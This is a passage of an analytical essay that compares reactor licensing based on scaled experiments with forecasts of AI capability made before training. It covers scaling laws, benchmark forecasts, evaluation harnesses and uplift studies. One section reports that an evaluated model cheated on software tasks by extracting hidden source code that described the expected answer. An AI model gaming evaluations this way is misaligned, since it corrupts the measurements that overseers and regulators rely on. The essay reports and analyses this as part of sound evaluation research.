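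These are good reasons not to adopt Meyer's numbers, but they don't answer his criticism. An undated draft of the NRC's *Licensing Safety Analysis for Loss-of-Coolant Accidents* would have considered the petition's issues in the agency's rulemaking instead of denying the petition. In practice the NRC is doing something close to that. Its proposed overhaul of July 2026, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, includes requirements on fuel that breaks up and escapes from the rods.

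The same proposal would let companies change some calculation methods without the NRC's prior review if they had an acceptable programme for verification, validation and uncertainty quantification. The agency would then depend more on how well companies check their own models and less on its own review of each method.

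## Approval of new reactor designs from scaled-down experiments

The accident models for existing US reactors draw on decades of experiments with similar cooling systems. A new design may depend on a system that no power plant has used before, such as one that feeds emergency water into the core by gravity alone. Companies usually test such a system in much smaller versions of the plant and use the results to check the computer programs that predict how the full-size plant would behave.

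### Two routes to an operating reactor

Under Part 50 of the NRC's regulations, the older US licensing route, a company gets a construction permit while some safety questions are still open, and an operating licence once it has settled them. Many countries similarly ask for a preliminary safety report during design and a final one for the operating licence, according to the IAEA's *Incorporation of advanced accident analysis methodology into safety analysis reports* (2003).

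The NRC added a second licensing route, Part 52, in 1989 (NRC, *Early site permits, standard design certifications, and combined licenses*). A reactor company can ask the agency to certify a standard design without naming a site. A power company that wants to build that design then applies for a combined licence to construct and operate the reactor. The certification assumes certain site conditions, so the power company has to show that its site meets them.

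The routes differ mainly in when the evidence has to be ready. With a construction permit, a company can start building while its experiments continue, and it bears the cost if they go badly. A company that wants a certified design has to finish the main experiments first, possibly before it has any customers, but every later buyer can rely on the same approval. Under hearing rules that apply from 3 December 2026, a disputed construction permit usually gets an 18-month schedule, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), while a combined licence that uses a certified design can get a faster one.

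### The evidence for a new safety feature

The main requirement is 10 CFR 50.43(e), which eCFR's *Additional standards and provisions affecting class 103 licenses and certifications* gives in its June 2026 wording. It applies to designs that differ significantly from the light-water reactors (reactors cooled by ordinary water) licensed before 1997, or that use "simplified, inherent, passive, or other innovative means" to stay safe. The company has to meet three conditions:

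- It must demonstrate how each safety feature performs, through analysis, tests, experience or a combination.
- It must show in the same way that the features' effects on one another are acceptable.
- Enough data must exist to assess the analytical tools over a sufficient range of normal operation, disturbances and specified accidents.

A company may use analysis to show that a feature works, but only if measurements exist to check the analysis. The regulation doesn't specify how much data is enough, so the NRC's reviewers have to decide.

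The alternative is to test a prototype plant over a similar range of conditions. A scaled-down model doesn't qualify, because federal regulations define a prototype as similar to the first or standard plant "in all features and size". The prototype may have extra safety equipment to protect the public during the tests, and the NRC can restrict where the company builds it and how it runs.

The regulation applies to design certifications, combined licences and operating licences, among others, but not to construction permits. The NRC could therefore permit construction of TerraPower's sodium-cooled Kemmerer plant without finding that these conditions were met. It must make that finding before it grants an operating licence.

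### Part 53 and the reforms of 2026

Recent reforms have kept this requirement but added ways to meet it. In March 2026 the NRC approved Part 53, a voluntary alternative to the two older routes, according to Campbell (2026) in *Navigating Nuclear*. Under its *Design requirements* section (eCFR), companies can use analysis, tests, prototype testing, operating experience or a combination. That section has no separate clause about having enough data to assess the analytical tools. However, the neighbouring *Analysis requirements* section (eCFR) requires companies to qualify their programs for the range of conditions in which they use them, which has much the same effect.

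Part 53 makes a bigger change in its use of probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how often accidents would happen and how serious they would be. Campbell notes that the rule gives this assessment a central role. For a new design, the estimates depend partly on failure rates for equipment with little operating history. Experiments on scaled-down cooling systems can't check those rates. Companies must update the assessment at least every five years, so they can correct it as they gain operating experience.

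On 22 October 2026 the NRC released a final rule adding paragraph 50.43(f), which lets a company support its application with the Department of Energy's or Department of War's earlier authorisation of a demonstration reactor. The company must explain how that authorisation meets the NRC's requirements, including 50.43(e), and address any differences in design, site, hazards or safety assumptions. According to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*, the rule takes effect 30 days after publication in the Federal Register.

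FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that opponents, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, feared the rule would bypass independent civilian oversight. The NRC replied that nothing in it "allows the NRC to forego an independent review". Yet according to the NRC's summary, the executive order behind the rule says that reviews should focus solely on risks from new uses and not revisit risks that the DOE or DOD has already addressed. It is hard to see how the agency can fully honour both statements. 50.43(e) requires data, but an authorisation is another agency's decision, and a reviewer who can't reopen that decision may not find out how good the data behind it were.

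Much will depend on the reviewers. NRC Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency had lost "the very senior, most experienced folks". In November the NRC also narrowed the role of its expert Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026).

The broader overhaul the NRC proposed in July contains 17 changes, Power Magazine reports. One would remove "increased standardization" as a reason for changing a certified design, according to the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp*.

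The new paragraph could work well for very small reactors. Radiant's Kaleidos, for example, would produce only 1 megawatt of electricity, so a company could build and test one at full size. Demonstrating a plant hundreds of times larger costs far more, and the NRC has relied on small experiments for plants of that size.

### Shrinking a reactor

Westinghouse designed the AP600, a reactor producing about 600 megawatts of electricity, to cool itself in an accident without pumps. Water drains into the core from tanks above it and boils. The steam condenses on the inside of the steel containment vessel, and the water runs back down.

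The forces that drive this flow are weak. A column of water 10 metres high produces only about one atmosphere of pressure, and a little extra friction or steam pressure can slow or stop the flow. Programs that simulate accidents therefore have to be accurate about small effects, and the IAEA lists some that they model poorly. Their calculations of condensation can be inaccurate, and their numerical methods can blur together layers of hot and cold water that don't mix in reality.

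To test such a system in a smaller model, engineers must choose dimensions that preserve the balance between the main physical effects. Suppose they build the model at a quarter of the plant's height, give its vessels and pipes 1/48 of the cross-sectional area, and use water at the same pressure. The speed of water flowing down under gravity is proportional to the square root of the height, so water in the model moves half as fast. It travels a quarter of the distance, so the accident takes half the time. The model holds 1/192 as much water and needs 1/96 of the reactor's power, so 625-kilowatt heaters can represent a core giving off 60 megawatts of decay heat.

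Engineers check these choices with dimensionless ratios, numbers without units that compare one effect with another. Two of them are

$$Fr = \frac{v}{\sqrt{g\,h}}, \qquad H = \frac{P\,t}{\rho\,V\,\lambda}.$$

The first, the Froude number $Fr$, compares the speed of the water, $v$, with the speed that gravity $g$ can produce over a height $h$. The second, $H$, compares the heat that the core releases, its power $P$ multiplied by the time $t$, with the heat needed to boil away all the water, where $\rho$ is the water's density, $V$ is its volume and $\lambda$ is the heat needed to boil a kilogram of it. In the quarter-height model, $v$ and $\sqrt{h}$ both halve, so $Fr$ stays the same. $H$ also stays the same, because it changes by a factor of $(1/96 \times 1/2)/(1/192) = 1$. For these two effects, the small accident should therefore follow the same course as the large one, but twice as fast.

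Other ratios can't be preserved at the same time. The table compares the quarter-height model with a hypothetical full-height model with 1/30 of the cross-section.

| Model compared with the plant | Quarter height | Full height |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-section | 1/48 | 1/30 |
| Volume of water | 1/192 | 1/30 |
| Speed of flow | 1/2 | 1 |
| Duration of the accident | 1/2 | 1 |
| Heater power | 1/96 | 1/30 |
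| Wall surface per litre of water | 6.9 times | 5.5 times |

The last row shows a distortion, a ratio that differs between the model and the plant. A narrow vessel has more wall for each litre of water, and hot metal walls keep heating the water after the pressure falls. If each square metre of wall gave off heat at the same rate as in the plant, the walls would supply about 3.5 times too much heat per litre in the quarter-height model, even though the accident lasts half as long there, and 5.5 times too much in the full-height model. A full-height model is also thin, which leaves little room for the sideways currents that can form in a wide vessel. Bubbles don't shrink with the pipes, so a bubble that would drift through a reactor pipe may nearly fill a pipe in the model.

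A distorted experiment can still be useful because engineers use it to check the accident program, rather than simply scaling its results up to the size of the plant. They simulate the test facility as built, including its oversized walls, and compare the simulation with the measurements. If the two agree, the program has probably handled the wall heat correctly along with everything else. But if wall heat dominates the experiment, good agreement is only weak evidence that the program handles the effects that would matter more in the reactor. Testing in facilities with different distortions helps, since a program with a hidden fault is less likely to match all of them. It may also reveal errors that change with size, as the errors did in the Brookhaven tests of emergency water bypassing the core.

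### From the AP600 to the AP1000

The NRC ran its own tests at various sizes to support the AP600 certification, in addition to Westinghouse's experiments. Taylor, then the NRC's senior staff executive, described these tests to the agency's commissioners in *Thermal-Hydraulic Five-Year Research Plan* (1996). He wanted to maintain a test facility at Oregon State University for pressurised-water reactors like the AP600, and another at Purdue University for boiling-water reactors. The NRC would use them to check applicants' designs independently and to collect data for validating programs. The facilities incorporated proprietary design information from Westinghouse and General Electric, and Taylor warned that both might have to be modified to avoid infringing it.

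The NRC had to rebuild some of its expertise to do this work. Taylor wrote that funding for research on reactor cooling had declined after the agency allowed realistic accident models in 1988. Until recent years, the agency had kept "little or no in-house capability" to assess safety issues independently for advanced or operating reactors. Its accident simulation programs had originated 20 to 30 years earlier to model large pipe breaks, and developers had patched them as passive designs appeared. A regulator in that position will struggle to notice what a company's report leaves out.

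The NRC certified the AP600 in 1999 and its larger successor, the AP1000, in 2006, without a prototype of either. No AP600 was ever built, so the AP1000 had no operating experience from the smaller plant to draw on, and the AP600 experiments were the obvious evidence to reuse.

The same dimensionless ratios determine whether small experiments cover a larger plant. The AP1000's core produces about 3,400 megawatts of heat, roughly 75 percent more than the AP600's. Removing the extra heat by sending 75 percent more water through the same pipes would take about three times the pressure, because friction rises with the square of the water's speed. Gravity supplies no more pressure if the tanks stay at the same height, so the designers need wider pipes or higher tanks, and each change alters some of the ratios. Faster steam can also carry more water out of the reactor vessel, leaving less to cool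 the fuel. The old data are good evidence for an effect if the larger plant's ratio for that effect falls within the range of the experiments. Otherwise the company needs new tests or has to allow for a larger error.

The NRC can also certify a design while leaving a particular question open. In 2023 it certified NuScale's small reactor without settling whether its steam generator tubes would withstand a certain kind of unstable flow. Water boils as it passes through these long, coiled tubes. A surge of water changes how much steam forms further along, which changes the resistance to flow. Because the resistance changes some time after the surge, the flow can swing back and forth. Repeated swings could wear or crack the tubes. A company that wants to build the design has to supply an acceptable method for predicting these swings and show that the tubes can survive them. This seems a sensible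 compromise as long as the open question affects one component and doesn't undermine the rest of the safety analysis.

### Building a model and reviewing it

The AP600 review helped change how the NRC handles accident models in general. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1120 and Standard Review Plan Section 15.0.2* (2002) traces two new nonbinding guidance documents to concerns from that review and from an investigation of the Maine Yankee plant. Regulatory Guide 1.203 is for companies that develop models, and section 15.0.2 of the Standard Review Plan is for the NRC staff who review them. The NRC's *Regulatory Guide* (2006) announced both and said that models the NRC had already approved would remain acceptable.

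The guide for companies divides the work into four elements:

1. Decide what the model has to do. The company specifies the plant, the accident and the quantity to predict, and ranks the physical processes that affect it.
2. Assemble the experiments. The company does the scaling analysis, looks for existing data, and runs new tests where there are gaps.
3. Build the model, including the programs and the procedures for using them.
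4. Assess the model. The company checks its individual formulas and then the whole program against experiments, and estimates the error that remains.

This order makes it harder for a company to start with the program it already owns and then look for experiments that suit it.

Industry representatives complained that the process was burdensome, and public comments asked whether a small change to an approved model needed all of it. The NRC staff added a section that lets companies do less for smaller changes, and the Advisory Committee agreed with the addition. For instance, a company that replaces one formula in an approved program may not have to repeat the entire assessment.

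The NRC's *Review of Transient and Accident Analysis Methods* (section 15.0.2, 2005) shows why this leniency carries some risk. It calls for companies to freeze a model before testing it, as the CSAU team did, because even a small change can have unexpected effects. Reviewers may review only the new material, but only if they first determine that nothing in it invalidates the earlier approval. For some changes, that may take nearly as much work as a full review.

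The same document calls for two kinds of experiment. Separate-effects tests isolate one process, such as steam condensing on cold water, and measure the error in the formula that describes it. Integral tests reproduce a whole system and can show whether the processes interact as the program predicts. The company must also identify scaling distortions and evaluate how they affect the comparison.

Reviewers have to look for errors that cancel out. A program could predict the right fuel temperature by underestimating the amount of water in the core and overestimating how well that water cools the fuel. The company therefore has to compare its predictions with all the important measurements, which would expose the wrong water level. The total uncertainty must also be smaller than the safety margin. If the predicted peak is 1,900 °F and the limit is 2,200 °F, the uncertainty must be less than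 300 °F.

The section also explains that a model's approximations are the parts likely to fail outside the tested range. Every accident program contains basic equations, such as those for conservation of mass and energy, that hold for a reactor of any size. But these have more unknowns than equations, so the program needs additional formulas, many of them approximations that hold over a much narrower range. The NRC's example is Newton's law of cooling. A program that uses it for heat flowing from a surface into a fluid becomes unreliable once the surface is hot enough to radiate significant heat, although the basic equations are still correct. A reviewer can therefore concentrate on the approximations when a company extrapolates.

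*Credibility Assessment Framework for Critical Boiling Transition Models* (Kaizer, Anzalone and colleagues) turns 40 years of NRC reviews into a detailed checklist for formulas that predict when boiling suddenly becomes much worse at carrying heat away from the fuel. A company has to identify which data it used to fit its formula and which it used to validate it. Reviewers also look for sparsely tested regions and for places where the formula errs on the unsafe side, since an average error over the whole dataset could hide either problem.

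A 2013 version of the NRC's *Review of Transient and Accident Analysis Methods*, written for a small reactor called mPower, requires new separate-effects and integral tests only where existing knowledge and data are insufficient. This is reasonable for a design made largely of familiar parts, but it gives the company seeking approval a reason to argue that its design is less novel than it looks.

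### Checks on the finished plant

A combined licence approves a plant's operation in advance, so it comes with a list of inspections, tests and analyses, each with an acceptance criterion set before construction. The NRC must find that the plant meets these criteria before the company can load fuel and start operating. The certification rule for NuScale's design, reproduced by CustomsMobile, incorporates NuScale's application, which has a chapter on these checks and the initial test programme.

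For a passive plant, one such check might be to let cold water run from an emergency tank into the open reactor vessel and measure the pipe's resistance to flow. If the accident model assumed a lower resistance, the company has to fix the pipe or redo the calculation. The test checks an input to the accident model but not its output, the predicted fuel temperature.

After loading fuel, the operators start the chain reaction at very low power and raise the power in stages, comparing the reactor's behaviour with predictions. They may also shut down a turbine or switch off a pump to see how the plant responds. These tests can reveal faults in construction and errors in the models of ordinary disturbances, but they are less useful for checking the detailed accident formulas. The NRC generally treats data from real plants only as supporting evidence, because a power station usually has too few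 instruments to show which part of a model is wrong.

During start-up tests, operators don't break a main coolant pipe while the core is hot, let the fuel heat up until its cladding bursts, or disable several safety systems at once to find out whether the remaining ones are enough. A drainage test with cold water can show that a pipe is too narrow, but it produces no steam, so it can't show whether steam from an overheated core would hold the water back.

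## Forecasts of AI capability made before training

A small training run is the closest equivalent AI developers have to a scaled-down reactor experiment. Reactor engineers use dimensionless ratios to determine where a small experiment stops resembling the plant, but AI developers have little that serves the same purpose.

Small training runs predict some properties of a large run better than others. Training loss, the error in predicting text, is the easiest to predict. The model's score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems, is harder, and what people could do with the finished model, which matters most to regulators, is the hardest. Developers often predict loss from computation and a benchmark score from loss, and then somebody has to judge what the score means for a real attack. Each step adds its own error and can magnify earlier ones.

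Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right, with the same probability $p$ each time. Its chance of finishing the task is $p^{10}$. A developer who predicts that $p$ will be 95 percent expects the model to succeed about 60 percent of the time. If $p$ turns out to be 90 percent, the model succeeds only 35 percent of the time, so an error of 5 percentage points in $p$ becomes an error of 25 points in the success rate. Progress among small models can also be hard to see, because raising $p$ from 50 to 70 percent raises the success rate only from 0.1 to 3 percent. A mistake often matters less in real tasks, because the model may notice it and try again.

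### The GPT-4 forecasts

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an early and unusually ambitious attempt to forecast a model's performance. To predict GPT-4's final loss on internal code kept out of the training data, OpenAI fitted a scaling law to models trained with the same methods but at most one ten-thousandth of the computation. It made the prediction shortly after the main run began, without using partial results from that run. OpenAI says the scaling law predicted the final loss "with high accuracy" and shows the match on a graph. Outsiders couldn't repeat the calculation because OpenAI kept GPT-4's size and training computation secret.

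OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a benchmark that asks for short programs in Python. Let $q$ be the average of $-\log(\text{pass rate})$ over a group of problems, so that a lower $q$ means a better model. OpenAI found that $q$ roughly followed

$$q = \alpha\,C^{-k},$$

where $C$ is the training computation and $\alpha$ and $k$ are constants fitted to smaller models. With invented numbers, suppose a small model has a $q$ of 2, which corresponds to a typical pass rate of 14 percent, and that a thousand times more computation halves $q$. The large model should then have a $q$ of 1 and a typical pass rate of 37 percent.

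For this forecast, the small models used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation. OpenAI registered its predictions before training ended and used only information from before the run, so this was a real test. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by difficulty. The published graph shows that GPT-4's score closely matched the prediction for the third-easiest group. OpenAI reports that its predictions for the other five groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 scored below the prediction on the easiest group.

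The 15 problems that OpenAI set aside matter a great deal for safety. The method needs an estimate of each small model's pass rate, so it works only for problems that every small model solves at least occasionally. A dangerous capability is likely to be one that small models never show. If a small model fails a problem 1,000 times in a row, its true pass rate could be as high as 0.3 percent, or it could be one in a million. The developer can't tell which from the failures alone, yet under the same invented assumption that $q$ halves, the large model would solve the problem about 5 percent of the time in the first case and 0.1 percent in the second.

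Some trends also change direction. Hindsight Neglect tests whether a model can judge a bet by its odds, regardless of how it turned out. Among earlier models, larger ones did worse on this task, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. Anyone who had extended the earlier trend would have predicted that GPT-4 would fail. The same mistake would be especially serious with a dangerous capability, because the declining scores would have looked reassuring.

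OpenAI said it planned to register forecasts for various capabilities before future large training runs began, and hoped other developers would do the same. In its review of the field, *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) describes a two-step method that Meta's Llama 3 team later disclosed. The team predicted the loss on each task from the amount of computation, then predicted the score from that loss. This brings the measured error closer to the task, but the second prediction still has to hold for a model larger than any used in the fit.

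### From loss to a benchmark score

Lourie and his co-authors re-examined an earlier study of 46 benchmark tasks to see how often the relationship between loss and score is regular enough to extrapolate. If it is, the scores should fall on a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. Only 18 of the tasks, or 39 percent, came close. On the other 28, scores got worse with larger models, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or were too noisy to show a clear trend.

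The choice of text for measuring the loss affected which training data looked better, even though the models and their scores stayed the same. The earlier researchers had trained some models on C4, a collection of web pages, and others on RedPajama, a different collection. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage, both sets of models followed the same line when scores were plotted against loss on web text, but the C4 models appeared much better when the loss was measured on computer code. On CoQA, a set of questions about conversations, switching the text reversed which training data looked better.

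Lourie and colleagues then compared ten tasks that two research projects had both used. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, one project found an erratic pattern while the other found a clean trend. The projects differed in details such as model design and the number of answer choices. A regulator reviewing a forecast would therefore need to know these details, much as the FAA wants the exact version of the software used in a seat simulation.

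The 39 percent figure is the share of tasks on which a line fits results that the researchers already had, not the chance that any given forecast will work. Predicting a larger model from smaller ones is harder, and such predictions might fail on some of the 18 tasks. The figure also comes from one set of models and tasks, and Lourie and colleagues expect that better methods might make scaling more regular. Some of the disorder may come from looking at too narrow a range of losses. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one project saw no trend because its models all had similar losses, but a trend appeared across the other project's wider range.

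*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces another problem with multiple-choice tests to the probability that a model puts on the wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 30 percent. If it spreads the rest evenly over many other possibilities, it picks the correct answer. If it gives one wrong option 35 percent, it picks that option and scores zero. To forecast the score, a developer has to predict how the probabilities of both the right and wrong options will change. The loss is of little help in predicting the wrong options' probabilities because it depends on the probability of the text that actually comes next.

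*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models, reports that researchers can predict a model's overall loss before training, but that abrupt changes during training make the same kind of extrapolation fail for individual capabilities. Some researchers therefore forecast specific behaviours directly. For example, they have used small models and partly trained copies of a large model to predict whether the large model will memorise a particular passage.

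### Predicting the largest Pythia model

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tried to find out how much smaller than the target model the test models can be before a forecast becomes useless. They studied mathematics problems that require a written solution, using Pythia, an open family of eight models with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Pythia's developers had saved copies of each model at several stages of training, so the researchers had data over a roughly 100,000-fold range of computation.

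One study predicted the score of a fully trained 12-billion-parameter model by fitting a formula to the results of models trained with less compute. The large model's score was already known but was left out of the fit, so the prediction could be checked against it. The study repeated this with different limits on the compute used to train the models in the fit. The test set consisted of 128 school-level problems and 128 from mathematics competitions.

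When models had one attempt per problem, forecasts became reliable once the fit included a model trained with at least about a hundredth of the target model's computation. With only smaller models, the error grew and the fitted constants became unstable. Within that range, the error levelled off at around 10 percent of $-\log(\text{pass rate})$. If the target model solved 5 percent of the problems, an error of that size would mean a forecast between about 3.7 and 6.7 percent. That is useful for planning but too imprecise to show that a score will stay below a limit of 6 percent.

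Schaeffer and colleagues also varied the number of attempts. Someone trying to break into a computer can often see whether an attack has worked and try again if it hasn't. A model that succeeds on 1 percent of independent attempts has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred. With 10,000 attempts per problem, the researchers needed models that used at least about a thirtieth of the target model's computation.

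One formula used model size and amount of training text as separate variables, and it fit the models trained with less computation more closely than a formula based on computation alone. However, it did not predict the largest model any better overall.

Another of their formulas might help with problems that small models never solve. It uses the probability that a model assigns to a correct solution written in advance. A small model that would never produce the solution still gives it some tiny probability, and researchers can measure whether that probability rises. The formula's constants stayed stable over about five orders of magnitude, but its overall errors were about the same as those of the other methods. It also needs the large model's own probability as an input, so a developer would have to forecast that probability before training.

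OpenAI had forecast GPT-4's coding results across three orders of magnitude, beyond the limit of two found in this study. Both results can be right, because OpenAI designed its training methods to behave predictably at different sizes and could choose problems that suited the forecast. The study's limit comes from one family of models on mathematics, and a different family could do better or worse.

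If the limit holds for larger models, a developer could also afford to stay within it. A planned run of $10^{26}$ operations would need a test model of about $10^{24}$, at roughly 1 percent of the computing cost. But the largest Pythia model used only about $2 \times 10^{22}$ operations. The planned run would be nearly 5,000 times larger, and the study can't show that the limit holds at that scale. The researchers also chose their formulas when they already knew the large model's results, so their backtest is weaker evidence than OpenAI's registered forecast.

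### Small average errors and the worst case

Instead of choosing a formula, researchers can train a second AI model to make the forecasts. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* with a small network called NeuNeu. The team includes all three researchers who had found regular scaling on only 39 percent of tasks. The team trained NeuNeu on the histories of 144 training runs, covering six model sizes from 90 million to 1 billion parameters and 24 sets of training data. It learned how scores on 66 tasks tend to develop, including irregular patterns that a fixed curve would miss.

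On runs left out of its training, NeuNeu's forecasts were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve, even though the curve had the advantage of using the true future loss. NeuNeu also worked on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters and on a 7-billion-parameter model with a different internal design. It predicted results on 13 tasks excluded from its training better than curves fitted to those tasks.

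This is an improvement, but NeuNeu doesn't make its forecasts before training. It uses scores from the first 20 percent of a run to predict the rest. By then, the developer has paid for a fifth of the run and a partly trained model exists. A developer could still use the method to learn partway through that a capability was growing faster than expected. So far, Hu and colleagues have tested it only on classification tasks, where the model picks from a set of answers, and not on tasks such as writing a program.

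An average error of 1.99 points across 66 tasks also puts almost no limit on the worst error. The forecast could be off by 1 point on 65 of the tasks and by 66 points on the last one. NeuNeu's errors were far more even than that on the main tasks that Hu and colleagues list, but they still ranged from 0.5 points on HellaSwag to 5.3 on BoolQ. Simply predicting the average BoolQ score from the training data gave an error of 7.0, so NeuNeu had learned rather little about that task. A regulator who worries about one capability needs the error for that capability, not just a good average over reading and general-knowledge tests.

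NeuNeu gives an 80 percent range with each forecast, and that range contained the true score 77.6 percent of the time. By design, about one result in five falls outside the range, and the range doesn't show how far outside. Reactor licensing requires 95 percent confidence that at least 95 percent of calculated temperatures are covered.

For safety, an estimate of the best score anyone is likely to get may be more useful than an average. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, 2026) used about 5,000 existing test results and tested more than 2,000 further models. Most were openly available models that developers or users had trained further after pre-training. For each of six benchmarks, the researchers estimated the score that 98 percent of models should fall below at a given amount of pre-training computation. At $10^{24}$ operations,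 that score is 54 percent on the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark and 83 percent on a test of following instructions.

The researchers fitted the curve to models from one period and tested it on models released in the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98 percent. Because only 2 percent of models are meant to score above the curve, an error of 2 points could double the number that do. On mathematics, newer models scored above the old curve more often than expected, because developers kept finding ways to get better results from the same amount of pre-training.

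Zhang and colleagues also limited these checks to amounts of computation they had already seen. The results therefore support predictions about the next models of familiar size, but provide much weaker support for predictions about a model larger than any before it. The curve also reflects the training methods of its time, and the researchers warn that a new kind of method could raise the whole curve.

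Training after pre-training has become a larger source of forecast error since GPT-4. In 2023 OpenAI found that GPT-4's exam results came mostly from pre-training, and that the base model did as well on multiple-choice questions as the version trained further on human feedback. Zhang and colleagues still see this pattern on a benchmark of broad knowledge, where pre-trained models score close to the upper curve. On mathematics and instruction following, pre-trained models fall far below it. A forecast based only on pre-training could therefore be accurate about what a model knows but much too low for what it can do after further training. The gap can keep growing after release if users can train the model themselves.

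### Several scores for the same model

Checking a forecast requires a reliable measurement of the finished model, and recent results suggest that one may not be available. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks to estimate its time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The estimate depended on how METR treated attempts in which the model cheated.

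GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR normally counts attempts that involve cheating as failures, which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent range of 5 to 40 hours. Discarding those attempts gives 71 hours, with a range of 13 to 11,400. Counting them as successes gives over 270 hours. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust.

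It is not obvious how to score the cheating, because a model that cheats on a task may or may not have been able to do it honestly. Finding and exploiting a flaw in the test software may also be a worrying skill. A developer who had forecast a horizon of 12 hours could claim success under METR's standard method, and a critic could dispute that claim by citing the 71-hour figure.

METR still concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It relied partly on other scores that OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a reasonable way to interpret an unclear result, but it means the evaluation can't serve as an independent check on the trend. METR also notes that OpenAI had to review and approve the post before publication, but says this changed none of its conclusions.

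The software around a model can matter just as much. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. A program called a harness passes each state of the game to the model and sends back its moves. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, reports results from two harnesses. The standard one carries forward only the notes that the model writes. The other, the Provider Adapter, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI built for its own models.

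| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's best score is 62.7 percent with one harness and 99.9 percent with the other. At low effort, the gap between the harnesses is 80 percentage points. With the standard harness, Astra did better with no extra reasoning than with a little. Someone forecasting its score before training would have had to predict both how capable the model would be and how the testers would set it up.

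*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that retaining GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and condensing its history raised its score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, with no change to the model itself. Work to bring out what a model can do is called elicitation, and users can continue it long after a developer has published the model's scores.

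Results from different set-ups are easy to mix up. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, although only the lower score came from the standard harness. The fair comparison is between 62.7 percent for Astra and 7.8 percent for Sol, which is still a very large rise. A regulator checking a forecast could make the same mistake and conclude that the model had improved much faster than it had.

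ARC Prize now publishes both scores, which seems right because they have different uses. The standard-harness score is better for comparing models from different companies. The higher score is more relevant to a safety limit, since a capable attacker would use whatever software worked best.

Before launching the benchmark, ARC Prize had also informally expected that AI models might solve the games but would need many more moves than people. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the median successful human tester on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize had designed the test and studied how earlier models failed at similar ones, but it was wrong that people would keep their advantage in the number of moves needed.

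### From a score to a dangerous capability

Even a correct benchmark forecast doesn't show how much a model would help someone cause harm. The most direct way to find out is to give the model to one group of people, withhold it from another, and compare how well they do on a safe version of a dangerous task. The difference between the groups is the model's uplift. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that such studies can take months, while new models arrive far more often. As a first step, it proposes estimating the uplift $U$ from benchmark scores $B_1, B_2, \ldots, B_n$ with a formula of the form

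$$U = \beta_1 B_1 + \beta_2 B_2 + \cdots + \beta_n B_n.$$

Researchers would estimate the weights $\beta_i$ from older models that have been through both kinds of test, with separate weights for biology, hacking and other fields. This is sensible, but there may be too little data for it to work. Each human study adds data on only one or a few models, and with three models and five benchmarks, infinitely many sets of weights would fit the results perfectly. The weights could also change from one generation of models to the next. Slightly better scores might make no difference to novices until a model is reliable enough for them to follow its instructions without expert help, at which point a small improvement might make a large difference.

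To use this formula before training, a developer would have to enter forecast scores, and the uncertainty in those scores would add to the uncertainty in the formula's weights. None of the four scaling studies tested this whole process, and their benchmarks mostly measure reading, reasoning, general knowledge and mathematics.

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) offers a more rigorous example. It predicts when language models will develop induction heads, small internal mechanisms that help a model continue a pattern from earlier in a text. The researchers published their predictions and their criteria for failure before collecting the data. They also created training runs in which the mechanism could not form, so they could count false alarms. Their early warning sign gave no false alarms in ten such runs on simple artificial languages, but it gave false alarms in all ten runs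 on a language designed to mislead it. A more elaborate sign then avoided false alarms in both cases.

Regulators rarely see a forecasting method tested this rigorously. Still, zero false alarms in ten runs is compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 26 percent. An induction head is also very different from a dangerous skill, and the forecast depends on signs that appear only after training begins. The trap is the most useful part of the work because it shows that an indicator can be perfect in one setting and useless in another that looks similar.

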